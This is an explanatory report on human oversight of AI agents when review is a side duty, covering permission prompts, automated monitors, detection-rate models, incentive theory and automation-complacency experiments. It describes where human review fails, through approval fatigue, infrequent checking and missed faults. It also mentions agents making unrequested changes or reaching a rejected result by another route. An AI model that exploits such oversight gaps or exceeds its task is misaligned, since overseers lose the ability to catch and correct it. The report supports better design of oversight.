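# Overseeing AI agents as a side duty: what happens to the quality of review

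## What overseeing AI agents as a side duty means, and how its quality is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, planning and taking actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, with little step-by-step instruction. Human oversight of an agent means checking what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The people who do this often have another job. For example, a software developer may approve an agent's commands while writing code, or a security analyst may look into warnings about agents between other cases. The work that takes up most of their time, and on which they are mainly appraised, is their primary task, and oversight is a side duty.

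On an ordinary morning, a developer at a payments company might have until noon to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. At 10:05 they describe it to a coding agent and turn to the release notes they also owe. At 10:07 the agent stops at a permission prompt, a request that someone approve an action before it runs. The command would run the test suite, and the developer approves it. Two more prompts follow, one to install a package and one to open a configuration file that happens to contain the production database password. The developer, halfway through writing a sentence, approves both. At 10:40 the agent reports that it has finished, with 300 lines of changes in six files. The developer reads the two billing files closely, skims the rest, and notices that the agent has also changed how refunds are rounded, which nobody wanted. They tell it to undo that change. The agent does so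 after four more prompts, and the fix goes out by 11:05. In that hour the developer answered seven prompts, reviewed a sizeable piece of code and caught one mistake, but their manager will ask about the bug rather than the review.

The details are invented, but the pattern is common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, describes it as typical for an agent to stop midway through a task and for the developer to have to approve or reject a command. Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the coding agent Claude Code, puts the number of such decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of a project, in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The interruptions are also hard to plan around. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of Claude Code's turns, the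 stretches between the agent starting work and stopping, ended within about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

### Where people step in

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and sorted their oversight work into configuring the agent, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing its output. Configuring and planning both come before the agent acts, so they can count together as setting limits. Approving single actions needs a place of its own, because developers who review code with care do not necessarily take the same care over approvals, as Wu and colleagues found. That leaves four points at which a person can oversee an agent:

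- setting limits beforehand, for instance with a list of files that the agent may never delete;
- approving actions one at a time, through permission prompts;
- watching the agent run, and interrupting it;
- post hoc review, which is checking the agent's output or record after it has acted.

These differ in what information the person has and what they can still change. Someone answering a prompt has to predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet, and that effect may never appear in the code. When the developer above let the agent open the file with the password, no line of the finished program changed, so even a perfect code review at 10:40 would have found nothing. In post hoc review, a person can reread the finished work but can't prevent damage the agent has already done, such as deleting a database.

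Nobody can do all of this for every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, monitoring, review in batches and help from AI. In practice, that help is often an automated monitor, a program (often itself an AI model) that checks agent actions and blocks or flags some of them. Claude Code used to request approval for every file write and shell command by default, so a user could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most of those prompts by default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the prompts come back.

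Automated monitoring changes the side duty but doesn't end it. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. Elsewhere, the monitor sends its flags to an analyst, who decides whether to dismiss each one, investigate it or escalate it to someone more senior, a process called alert triage. The analyst no longer chooses what to look at, and never sees a harmful action that the monitor misses, however alert they are.

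### Four ways to arrange the work

The same prompt or alert can land on people in quite different situations.

| Arrangement | What the person does between checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side duty | Their primary task, with its own deadlines | The developer with the billing bug |
| On-call duty | Their own work, until an alert obliges them to drop it within an agreed time | An engineer who takes urgent alerts for a week |
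| Rotating shift | Review work for a fixed turn, after which a colleague takes over | A team whose members each take the alert queue one morning a week |
| Dedicated reviewer | Nothing but reviewing or watching, for the length of a shift | An analyst whose whole job is to review flagged agent actions |

These categories overlap. Someone on a rotating shift is a dedicated reviewer for that shift if the team takes away their other work; otherwise, review is a scheduled side duty. Control rooms also have the combined position, in which one person holds two control-room or watch roles at the same time. As with a side duty, the person has to divide their attention between two jobs, though in a combined position both may consist of watching.

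Overseeing agents becomes a side duty by default if an organisation doesn't decide who should do it. The review prompt appears on the screen of whoever started the agent, so no one has to hire or schedule a reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, although they think developers and the organisations that deploy agents should share it.

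A good argument for the arrangement is that the person who gave the task knows what they wanted. A stranger could recognise a command that wipes a disk, but could not have known that the refunds were supposed to stay as they were. This knowledge matters a great deal if the usual fault is a misunderstanding, and Wu and colleagues' respondents most often gave a misunderstood task or wrong direction as their reason for intervening. A dedicated reviewer would probably have to ask the developer what they wanted.

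The person who gives an agent a task also wants it finished, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles so that whoever oversees the agent does not benefit from approving its output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) allows one person to be both user and overseer, like a radiologist who works with a diagnostic system and overrides its errors. But it defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation explicitly assigns and trains people. By that standard, having two roles was less of a problem for the developer than never being assigned the oversight role or given time for it.

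### Measuring the quality of oversight

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are useful for designing an overseer's job, but they don't provide a numerical measure of oversight quality.

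The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* comes closer, because its conditions follow one another in time. Information about a problem has to be available to the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly, and who must then be able to do something that still helps. Each step can carry a rate:

oversight quality = share of faulty actions seen × detection rate among those seen × share of detections acted on correctly and in time

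An action counts as "seen" here if it was presented to a person for judgement, even if that person clicked the prompt away unread. Such inattention instead lowers the detection rate, which is the share of real faults that the reviewer catches. The rates can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, as long as each rate covers only the faults that made it through the previous step.

Suppose an agent takes 100 faulty actions in a month. A person reviews half of them, recognises 80% of those as faulty, and deals with 90% of the recognised faults correctly and in time. Review therefore stops 36 of the 100 faults (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36), far fewer than the 80% recognition rate alone would suggest. Of the 64 that still do damage, 50 were never reviewed, 10 were reviewed but not recognised, and 4 were recognised but handled wrongly or too late.

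Showing people more improves oversight only if their detection rate doesn't fall too far. If the share seen rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, quality rises to 0.65. But a busy person with nearly twice as many prompts may read each one less carefully, and if the detection rate falls below about 0.44, oversight is worse than it was before the extra prompts. The four arrangements might differ most in how well detection holds up under load.

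Three problems can lower the detection rate. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, usually because it has been reliable. The vigilance decrement is the drop in detection the longer someone watches. Approval fatigue is approving prompts with less and less attention after many of them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes to all the clicking on "approve". A dedicated reviewer doesn't face the competing deadline but has no obvious protection from any of these problems.

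The last factor can fail even when the reviewer is right. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. According to EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser could therefore notice a wrong category and still not change it.

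### Why an approval log is not enough

Many organisations will already have some record of prompts and answers, but the three rates that measure the quality of review can't be calculated from it. The record leaves out actions that ran without a prompt, so it doesn't give the share of actions seen. It doesn't mark which approved actions were faulty, so it doesn't give the detection rate. It may show a rejection, but not whether the agent then reached the same bad result by another route.

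Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and it takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may well be true, but an approval rate can't establish it, because it doesn't measure how many faulty actions reviewers catch. Two reviewers could each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for faulty actions, and reject 30. If one rejects all 10 faulty actions and 20 sound ones, while the other rejects 30 sound actions, both have an approval rate of 97%, but their detection rates are 100% and zero. Anthropic did later test detection by planting dangerous commands among the prompts.

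The second reviewer made both possible errors, a miss (letting a fault through) and a false alarm (rejecting a sound action). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a real signal from noise. Signal detection studies report both error rates together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are AI models, shows why both are needed, since an overseer can reject 99% of errors and also reject 58% of correct recommendations. It also records whether a rejection names the criterion that the error violated, because an overseer that rejects readily will catch some faults by chance.

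*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula. In its model a fault leaves a trace of size b in noisy evidence. The precision of the evidence, I, is the sum of some baseline information, the reviewer's skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and whatever an automated checker contributes. The reviewer rejects when the evidence passes a threshold, and the choice of threshold fixes the false-alarm rate α. The probability of a miss is then

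Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − b√I)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take b√I = 2. A reviewer who tolerates false alarms on 5% of sound actions catches 64% of the faults. One who tolerates 20% catches 88%, with the same skill and the same evidence. If false alarms cost nothing, the way to a perfect detection rate would be to reject everything.

Wrong rejections waste time, and how much they waste depends on the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are really faulty. Suppose 10 actions in 1,000 are faulty, and a reviewer catches 8 of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about one rejection in seven is right. If a monitor screens the actions first, so that 200 of every 1,000 that reach the reviewer are faulty, then four rejections in five are right, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed. Comparing a developer who answers raw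 prompts with an analyst who handles screened alerts is therefore risky unless the base rates are known.

Delay is the time from the faulty action, or from the alert about it, to an effective response. The tolerable delay depends on the action. The altered refunds could wait until the review at 10:40 because the code had not been released, but a leaked password would have needed a faster response. Most actions seem to allow some delay. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents on its public API and judged that only 0.8% looked irreversible. An average delay over all actions would hide slow responses to those few.

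An organisation can measure a reviewer's detection rate directly with a seeded test, placing harmless fake faults among real items and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these fakes canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also caution that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to evaluate performance. The test may also overstate the reviewer's usual detection rate. When real faults are rare, a reliable figure may require enough fakes to make faults more common than usual, and a reviewer who has learned to expect fakes may look harder than they otherwise would.

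## What models of attention, waiting and incentives predict

Two equally skilled reviewers may catch very different shares of an agent's faults if one of them also has other work to do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, which means weighing the disruption of interrupting a person against the risk of letting an agent act alone. When oversight is a side duty, even a single agent raises this problem, because the reviewer's primary task needs the same attention. Simple models show how the arrangement of the work could affect the quality of review.

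### How often someone looks

Suppose a developer leaves an agent running in one window, works in another, and glances at the agent every T minutes. At some point the agent starts copying customer records to a public folder. The mistake stays visible for w minutes before it scrolls off the screen. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment between two looks, and w is no longer than T, the chance that a look falls within those w minutes is w/T. If the developer recognises the fault with probability d when looking at it, then

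chance of catching the fault = d × w/T

The developer's chance of catching a fault is (w/T) × d, where w/T is the share of faults they see and d is the share of those they recognise. With w = 5, T = 20 and d = 0.8, the chance is 0.2. The developer misses four in five faults, mostly because they were looking at something else.

A dedicated reviewer who looked every five minutes with the same d would catch 80% of these faults. The advantage almost disappears for a fault that stays visible for an hour. The developer then gets three looks at it, and if each look is an independent chance, catches it 99% of the time. (Independence is generous, since someone who misreads a command once may well misread it again.)

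People look at irregular intervals, not fixed ones. If the developer looks at random moments, on average once every 20 minutes, the chance of catching a five-minute fault drops from 20% to 18%, because two looks sometimes fall within the same fault. A permission prompt, by contrast, stays open until someone answers it, so the developer can't miss it by looking away, and the chance of catching a fault depends only on d.

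### The best interval between looks

More looks catch more faults, but each look takes time from something else. Suppose that faults begin at a rate of f per minute, that each one costs L per minute until someone finds it, and that a look costs c and always reveals a fault. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two looks, so it runs for T/2 minutes. The total cost per minute is

c/T + fLT/2

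The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

best T = √(2c/(fL))

Suppose each look costs $1 of the developer's time, a fault begins on average once every 1,000 minutes (f = 0.001), and an undetected fault costs $20 a minute. The best interval between looks is then 10 minutes, and the total cost is 20 cents a minute. If the developer recognises a fault only 80% of the time, they should look a little more often, about every 8 minutes, because a fault they miss continues until a later look.

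Many people check much less often than that. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the dominant practice is to let the agent work from start to finish and inspect only the final result. For a 40-minute task with the numbers above, a single check at the end costs about 43 cents a minute, a little over twice the minimum.

If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval grows tenfold, to 100 minutes. A manager who discovered that a fault had run for 95 minutes might call the developer complacent, even though the developer had checked as often as they should. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a miss does not by itself prove complacency, because even someone who checks optimally will miss things. Showing complacency requires working out the best rate of checking and showing that the person fell below it. They add, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's aviation safety article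 *Complacency*, that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor system design.

The case for not looking is even stronger when faults come and go. Suppose faults arise at a rate of f per minute, each is visible for only w minutes, and missing one costs a fixed amount K. If a look detects a visible fault with probability d, it has a chance of about f × w × d of catching one, so a look that costs c is worthwhile only if fwdK is greater than c. With f = 0.001, w = 5 and d = 0.8, a miss has to cost more than $250 to justify a $1 look. If faults are 100 times rarer, it has to cost more than $25,000. When a miss costs less than the threshold, the best policy is never to look, which means missing every fault.

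Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such a benchmark for a flight simulation with three equally important tasks. Participants had to steer, manage fuel, and watch gauges that an automated system usually corrected. The researchers had people look at one display at a time, to the beat of a metronome, and measured how performance changed with the rate of looking. From this they calculated that the best policy was to check the steering display every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

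Bagheri and Jamieson then compared this with eye movements from an earlier experiment. People whose automation was always highly reliable checked the gauges less than was optimal, a possible sign of complacency. Their checking became more efficient after the first half hour, though, and by the eighth ten-minute block it was about as good as other participants'. The researchers took this improvement as evidence against complacency, because complacency should grow with exposure to a reliable system.

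Their best rate for checking the gauges hardly depended on how reliable the automation was, whereas the square-root formula gives a lower rate when faults are rarer. This is because they counted the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two was as bad as missing seven out of seven. If every missed failure does the same amount of harm, it makes sense to check a more reliable system less. Whether a reviewer counts as complacent therefore depends partly on how misses are scored.

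### When the reviewer bears little of the loss

The best interval for an organisation may not be the best one for the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer bears the full cost of each look, in time lost from their own work, but only 1/25 of the loss from a fault, perhaps through a slightly worse appraisal. Replacing L with L/25 in the formula makes the reviewer's best interval √25, or five, times as long, so in the example they would look every 50 minutes instead of every 10. That raises the organisation's cost from 20 to 52 cents a minute but lowers the reviewer's own cost from about 10 cents to 4.

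Long gaps between looks can also be justified. If each look breaks the developer's concentration and really costs $4 instead of $1, the best interval for the organisation doubles too. Nobody can tell this apart from neglect using only a record of how often someone looked. A dedicated reviewer might bear just as little of the loss but give up much less by looking. If a look costs them 4 cents, a 1/25 share of the loss is enough to make them look every 10 minutes.

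### Waiting for the end of a block of work

In alert triage, a monitor decides when there is something to look at, and the delay comes from the person finishing what they are doing. Suppose they work in uninterrupted blocks of length B and deal with alerts only between blocks. An alert that arrives at a random moment during a block waits on average

E[B²]/(2E[B])

where E means the average over blocks. If every block lasts 30 minutes, this is 15 minutes. If half the blocks last 10 minutes and half last 50, the average block is still 30 minutes, but the average wait is about 22 (1,300/60). The long blocks take up five-sixths of the working time, so five-sixths of the alerts arrive during one of them and wait 25 minutes on average. The remaining sixth wait 5 minutes.

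Breaking up the longest blocks therefore helps most. If the person pauses once in the middle of each 50-minute block to check for alerts, the average wait halves, to about 11 minutes. If someone can undo an action only within 15 minutes, the pause also raises the share of alerts the person reaches in time from 42% to 67%.

Waits can be longer if the alerts don't arrive at random. A developer may start an agent and then turn straight to a block of other work. If the agent stops at a permission prompt a minute later, it will wait for almost the whole block. With the same mixture of blocks, the average wait would be close to 30 minutes. The wait itself is harmless, but it gives the developer a reason to approve prompts quickly or turn them off.

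A dedicated reviewer has no other work to finish but may still be busy with an earlier alert. If alerts arrive at random and each takes four minutes, the average wait is 1.3 minutes when the reviewer is busy 40% of the time, 8 minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. An organisation that keeps its dedicated reviewers almost fully occupied therefore loses most of their speed advantage.

### Sending people more to review

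All these formulas treat d as fixed, although it may fall as a person gets more to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this decline by comparing two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions to send to a human. One sends five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but can produce a worse result, because the routine actions use up attention that the human needs for the dangerous one. The results come from modelling on scored data, without human reviewers, so they show that sending more actions can make oversight worse, but not how many it would take with a real person.

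In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) also assume that people perform worse as their load increases. They prove that, for any given load, the best policy is to refer the cases in which a human check most reduces the expected loss. These may not be the cases that look most dangerous, because if a monitor is almost certain that a command will wipe a database, it can block the command itself and a human check adds little. The organisation still has to choose the load, which requires knowing how quickly the reviewer's performance falls as load increases. A person with a demanding primary task may have less attention to spare, so the best number of referrals is probably lower for them than for a dedicated reviewer.

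### What people are rewarded for

One reason a reviewer might bear only 1/25 of the loss is that an employer can more easily see whether a feature shipped than whether someone read a command carefully. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of its examples is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect creative thinking and writing.

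In the main version of their model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the burden of working depends only on the total. The worker will work up to some number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that time is divided. A bonus for the measured task moves all the worker's attention to it, because time spent on the other task earns nothing extra.

Suppose a developer is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. Each hour of coding is worth $100 to the employer, but only if the developer also spends one hour that day reviewing the agent's work, because otherwise some fault destroys the gain. The developer is willing to follow an instruction to code for seven hours and review for one, which produces $700. With a bonus for features, they might work nine hours, all on features, and produce nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an unmeasured task, here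 review, is essential in this way, the best bonus for the measured task is zero.

That is an extreme case, since many people would do some review without being paid extra for it. Another version of the model allows for this. If the employer can measure the rewarded task exactly, then

best bonus = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 10 for coding, B₂ is 20 for review and k is 0.4, the best bonus is 2, although the coding itself is worth 10. If k is 0.6, the best bonus is −2, and the employer should slightly discourage coding. But if coding makes review easier, k is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

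Besides adjusting the bonus, employers can make review easier to measure, for example with seeded tests, and then reward it directly. They can also take away the competing work for a few hours, so that the reviewer gives up less by reviewing. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard such restrictions as a substitute for rewards, most useful where performance is hard to measure.

Their model also covers how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer should make only one worker responsible for each task, because sharing a task exposes both workers' pay to luck in how it is measured. It should also put the tasks that are hardest to measure in one job, with weaker bonuses, and the easiest in the other. For reviewing AI agents' work, this favours dedicated reviewers on a more or less fixed wage, alongside developers whose pay can depend on output.

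Holmstrom and Milgrom call this part of their analysis a first pass. They note that their job-design model leaves out tasks that make each other easier, which is an important omission here because giving an agent a task and reviewing the result may be such a pair. If so, the effort saved by having one person do both could outweigh the benefit of separate jobs. The model also leaves out rotation between jobs, so we can't use it to judge whether a weekly turn at reviewing would work as well as a permanent post.

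Making review a separate job doesn't remove the measurement problem either. If a manager judges dedicated reviewers by the number of alerts they close, a quick dismissal counts as much as a careful investigation. The real cases that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fit their theory, but they concern sales staff and fast-food restaurants, where franchise owners have much stronger financial incentives than the managers of company-owned branches. Reviewers of AI agents may respond differently to incentives, especially if they care about preventing harm.

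### Tasks that compete for the same mental resources

Someone with every reason to review carefully may still be unable to do it while doing something else. Christopher Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, argues that the difficulty of doing two tasks at once depends on which mental resources they share. He distinguishes tasks along four dimensions, also set out in his *Multiple resources and performance prediction* (2002): the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or acting), the type of material (verbal or spatial), the sense (sight or hearing), and the visual channel (focal vision, which we use to read, or ambient vision, which helps us keep our balance).

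A simple version of the model gives each pair of tasks an interference score from 0 to 8. Each task adds 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets another point for each dimension on which the tasks make the same demand. A plausible scoring for someone who is writing release notes might be:

| | Reading an agent's log while writing | Listening for an alarm tone while writing |
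|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the two tasks | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| Both need perception and thought | 1 | 1 |
| Both use words | 1 | 0 |
| Both use sight | 1 | 0 |
| Both use focal vision | 1 | 0 |
| **Interference score** | **8** | **4** |

An audible alarm should therefore help someone who is writing notice that something has happened, but they still have to stop writing and read the log to judge whether the agent did anything wrong. A dedicated reviewer who follows two logs at once has the same problem, since following each log requires reading and thought.

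The score doesn't show which of the two tasks will suffer. In a driving-simulator study that Wickens describes, a version of the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variation in how well they did a second task in the car. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because the drivers treated that as their primary task and protected it. If developers protect their coding too, the review will suffer most. But people don't always protect the more important task, and Wickens gives interruptions and phone calls while driving as examples.

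Wickens also stresses that his model predicts relative differences between conditions, not absolute levels of performance, so a score of 8 instead of 4 can't be converted into a number of missed faults. The other models have a similar limitation, because their results depend on quantities that researchers can measure only by observing real people. For example, if long hours of watching lower the dedicated reviewer's d from 0.8 to 0.6, the reviewer, who looks every five minutes, catches three times as many five-minute faults as the developer, who looks every 20 minutes. If the reviewer's d falls to 0.15, the developer catches more.

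## Laboratory experiments: watching automation alongside other tasks and as the only task

To measure what share of faults people notice, researchers have to plant faults and count the misses. Psychologists have done this in laboratories since the 1940s, first with people whose only task was to watch, and later with people who supervised a machine while doing other work. The results seem to conflict. People supervise badly when they have several tasks, and removing the other tasks appears to solve the problem. But people whose only task is to watch also miss things, and often get worse within half an hour.

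### Watching gauges while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known experiments on supervising automation alongside other work, using a flight simulation on a personal computer (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment.

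Each of the 24 participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a program that monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from the middle of its gauge. Usually the program detected this, turned on a red warning light and fixed the fault within four seconds. Sometimes the program missed the fault, and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault disappeared.

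The instructions made the gauges a side duty. During practice, participants did all three tasks by hand and gave them equal attention. The experimenters then told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the program would take over the gauges. They also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

For some participants, the program caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, which left two for the person. For others, it caught 9, which left seven. For the rest, it switched between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone worked through four half-hour sessions, and the program caught no faults in the last 20 minutes.

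After the first 40 minutes, people whose program varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose program had constant reliability did far worse. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects later papers from the same laboratory, which report an average detection rate of about 32%. That figure must refer to the people with constant reliability. When participants monitored the gauges by hand, they caught over 75% of faults. Detection dropped after only about 20 minutes with the program.

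The group that caught more faults did not differ significantly from the other group in steering or fuel management, and both responded equally fast to the faults they caught. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference. But it seems the people whose automation had constant reliability could have checked the gauges more often without doing their other tasks much worse.

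The researchers' explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that someone forms on first encountering a device and then stops questioning. A program that behaves the same way from one ten-minute period to the next gives people little reason to question it. When the program failed completely in the last 20 minutes, people used to constant reliability began to detect more failures, but they never caught up with the others.

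The program can still improve detection overall when the person supervising it catches few of the faults it misses. If the program catches 87.5% of faults and the person catches 32% of the rest, together they catch about 92%, compared with about 75% for people working by hand. If the program catches only 56%, together they catch about 70%, slightly less than a person without a program. These figures are rough because the 32% is an average, but people using a poor program can evidently catch fewer faults than they would without one if they supervise it as loosely as a good one.

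### The same gauges with nothing else to do

In the second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program's reliability was constant. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people had missed them earlier because they had other work and had been told to put it first.

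The experiments don't separate those two causes. Someone who had to steer but whose main job was watching the gauges might have done better than 32%. This matters less for staffing, because a real side duty usually involves both causes.

Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests that the amount of other work matters too. When a program took over the steering or the fuel, people who were watching the gauges without automated help responded faster to faults, and probably more accurately. But the benefit shrank over four rounds of practice. An experienced person may find steering or managing fuel so easy that automating it helps less.

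Most real supervisors would see faults far less often than every few minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only watched the engine display, and a third did a simple visual watching task with no flight simulation.

| What people did | Detection early and late in the half-hour |
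|---|---|
| Engine display plus steering and fuel | More people caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten |
| Engine display only | Equally good in both periods |
| Simple watching task only | More people caught the signal in the first ten minutes than in the last ten |

People who did all three tasks were also worse at catching the automation's one failure than at catching engine faults when they controlled the engine by hand. So the problem in the 1993 experiment wasn't limited to automation that fails often.

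More surprisingly, of the two groups with a single task, only the one with the simple display got worse. The engine display may have kept people interested by giving them more to look at. If so, a dedicated reviewer's performance would depend partly on whether the material is interesting, and an agent's log can be either a varied account of someone's project or 400 nearly identical file reads.

### How reliability affects checking

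In the 1992 report, people monitored a program that caught 56% of faults about as badly as one that caught 87.5%. They did better when the program switched between those two rates, even though its average reliability was 72%. The lack of a difference between the two constant rates is weak evidence, because the experiment had 24 people split into four groups. Other studies have found an effect of reliability. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe a 1993 study by May and colleagues in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots and also found more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

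Even the better program in these experiments missed one fault in eight, and few people would keep using a tool that unreliable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and one part of the research tested whether they would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and as reliability rose, they trusted the system more and caught fewer failures.

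People's monitoring of highly reliable systems continued to decline as they spent more time with the systems, according to Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies. When a system hardly ever fails, people get little practice in catching its failures, even after many hours of using it.

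Bailey and Scerbo's participants, who were also flying, did worst at monitoring the displays that demanded more thought. This seems to contradict the good results for the complex engine display in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. The explanation may be that a demanding display holds the attention of someone who has nothing else to do, but is the first thing a busy person neglects. If so, making review a side duty instead of a dedicated task does the most harm when the agent's output is most complicated.

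People also adjust their checking to what they have heard about a system. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) asked people to control simulated air traffic with a program that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The program failed only once, and the researchers varied what they told participants about its reliability. Participants were better at catching the failure if it came when they expected low reliability. Whoever deploys an agent might therefore improve review simply by telling reviewers which kinds of task it tends to get wrong. This works only if the warnings are accurate, because reviewers who expect trouble in one place may relax elsewhere.

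Bowden and colleagues also tested a common argument for automation, that it frees people to do their other work better. Participants paid less attention to the automated task and said the program reduced their workload, but they did no better on the tasks it didn't handle. They also reported feeling less engaged.

A busy person may also be slow to learn that a system has become less reliable. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under a high workload might stop tracking a system's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. This is a conjecture, since participants in the experiment had only one task. It would help to explain why a program with varying reliability keeps people alert only if they notice the changes. An AI agent may be excellent at writing tests and poor at changing databases, but a developer who misses its database errors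 will think it is good at both.

None of this shows that people check too little, because the models of attention imply that a reliable system needs fewer checks. The gauge experiments are stronger evidence than most, because people whose automation had constant reliability could apparently have caught more failures without giving up much.

### Whether training, expertise or a turn at the task helps

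Most participants in these experiments were new to the task, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention. They also concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. In their account, people tend to favour the tasks they do by hand over the automated one.

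A study in Morrison's collection compared eight pilots with 12 non-pilots on the flight simulation. The pilots caught about 70% of faults by hand and about 55% when supervising the program. They did better than the non-pilots overall but showed the same kind of drop. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots could choose whether to use an automated aid. A third of them kept using it throughout a period when it was failing. Being skilled at flying doesn't seem to make people skilled at supervising automation, and the same may be true of skill in software development.

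Changing the display has not helped much either. Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and neither worked. Looking does matter, since eye-tracking studies find that people who miss failures look at the automated task less, but people can have a task in view without thinking about it. A permission prompt in the middle of a developer's screen could have the same problem.

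Some people are more prone to complacency than others. Gawron summarises a 2001 NASA study in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then did the flight simulation. Those who scored high for complacency were worse at both monitoring and steering. Merritt and colleagues later developed a questionnaire with a scale specifically about monitoring, and tested it on 475 people online. Its scores had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in imagined situations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. That might be useful for choosing reviewers, but the study asked people how often they would check and did not observe them checking.

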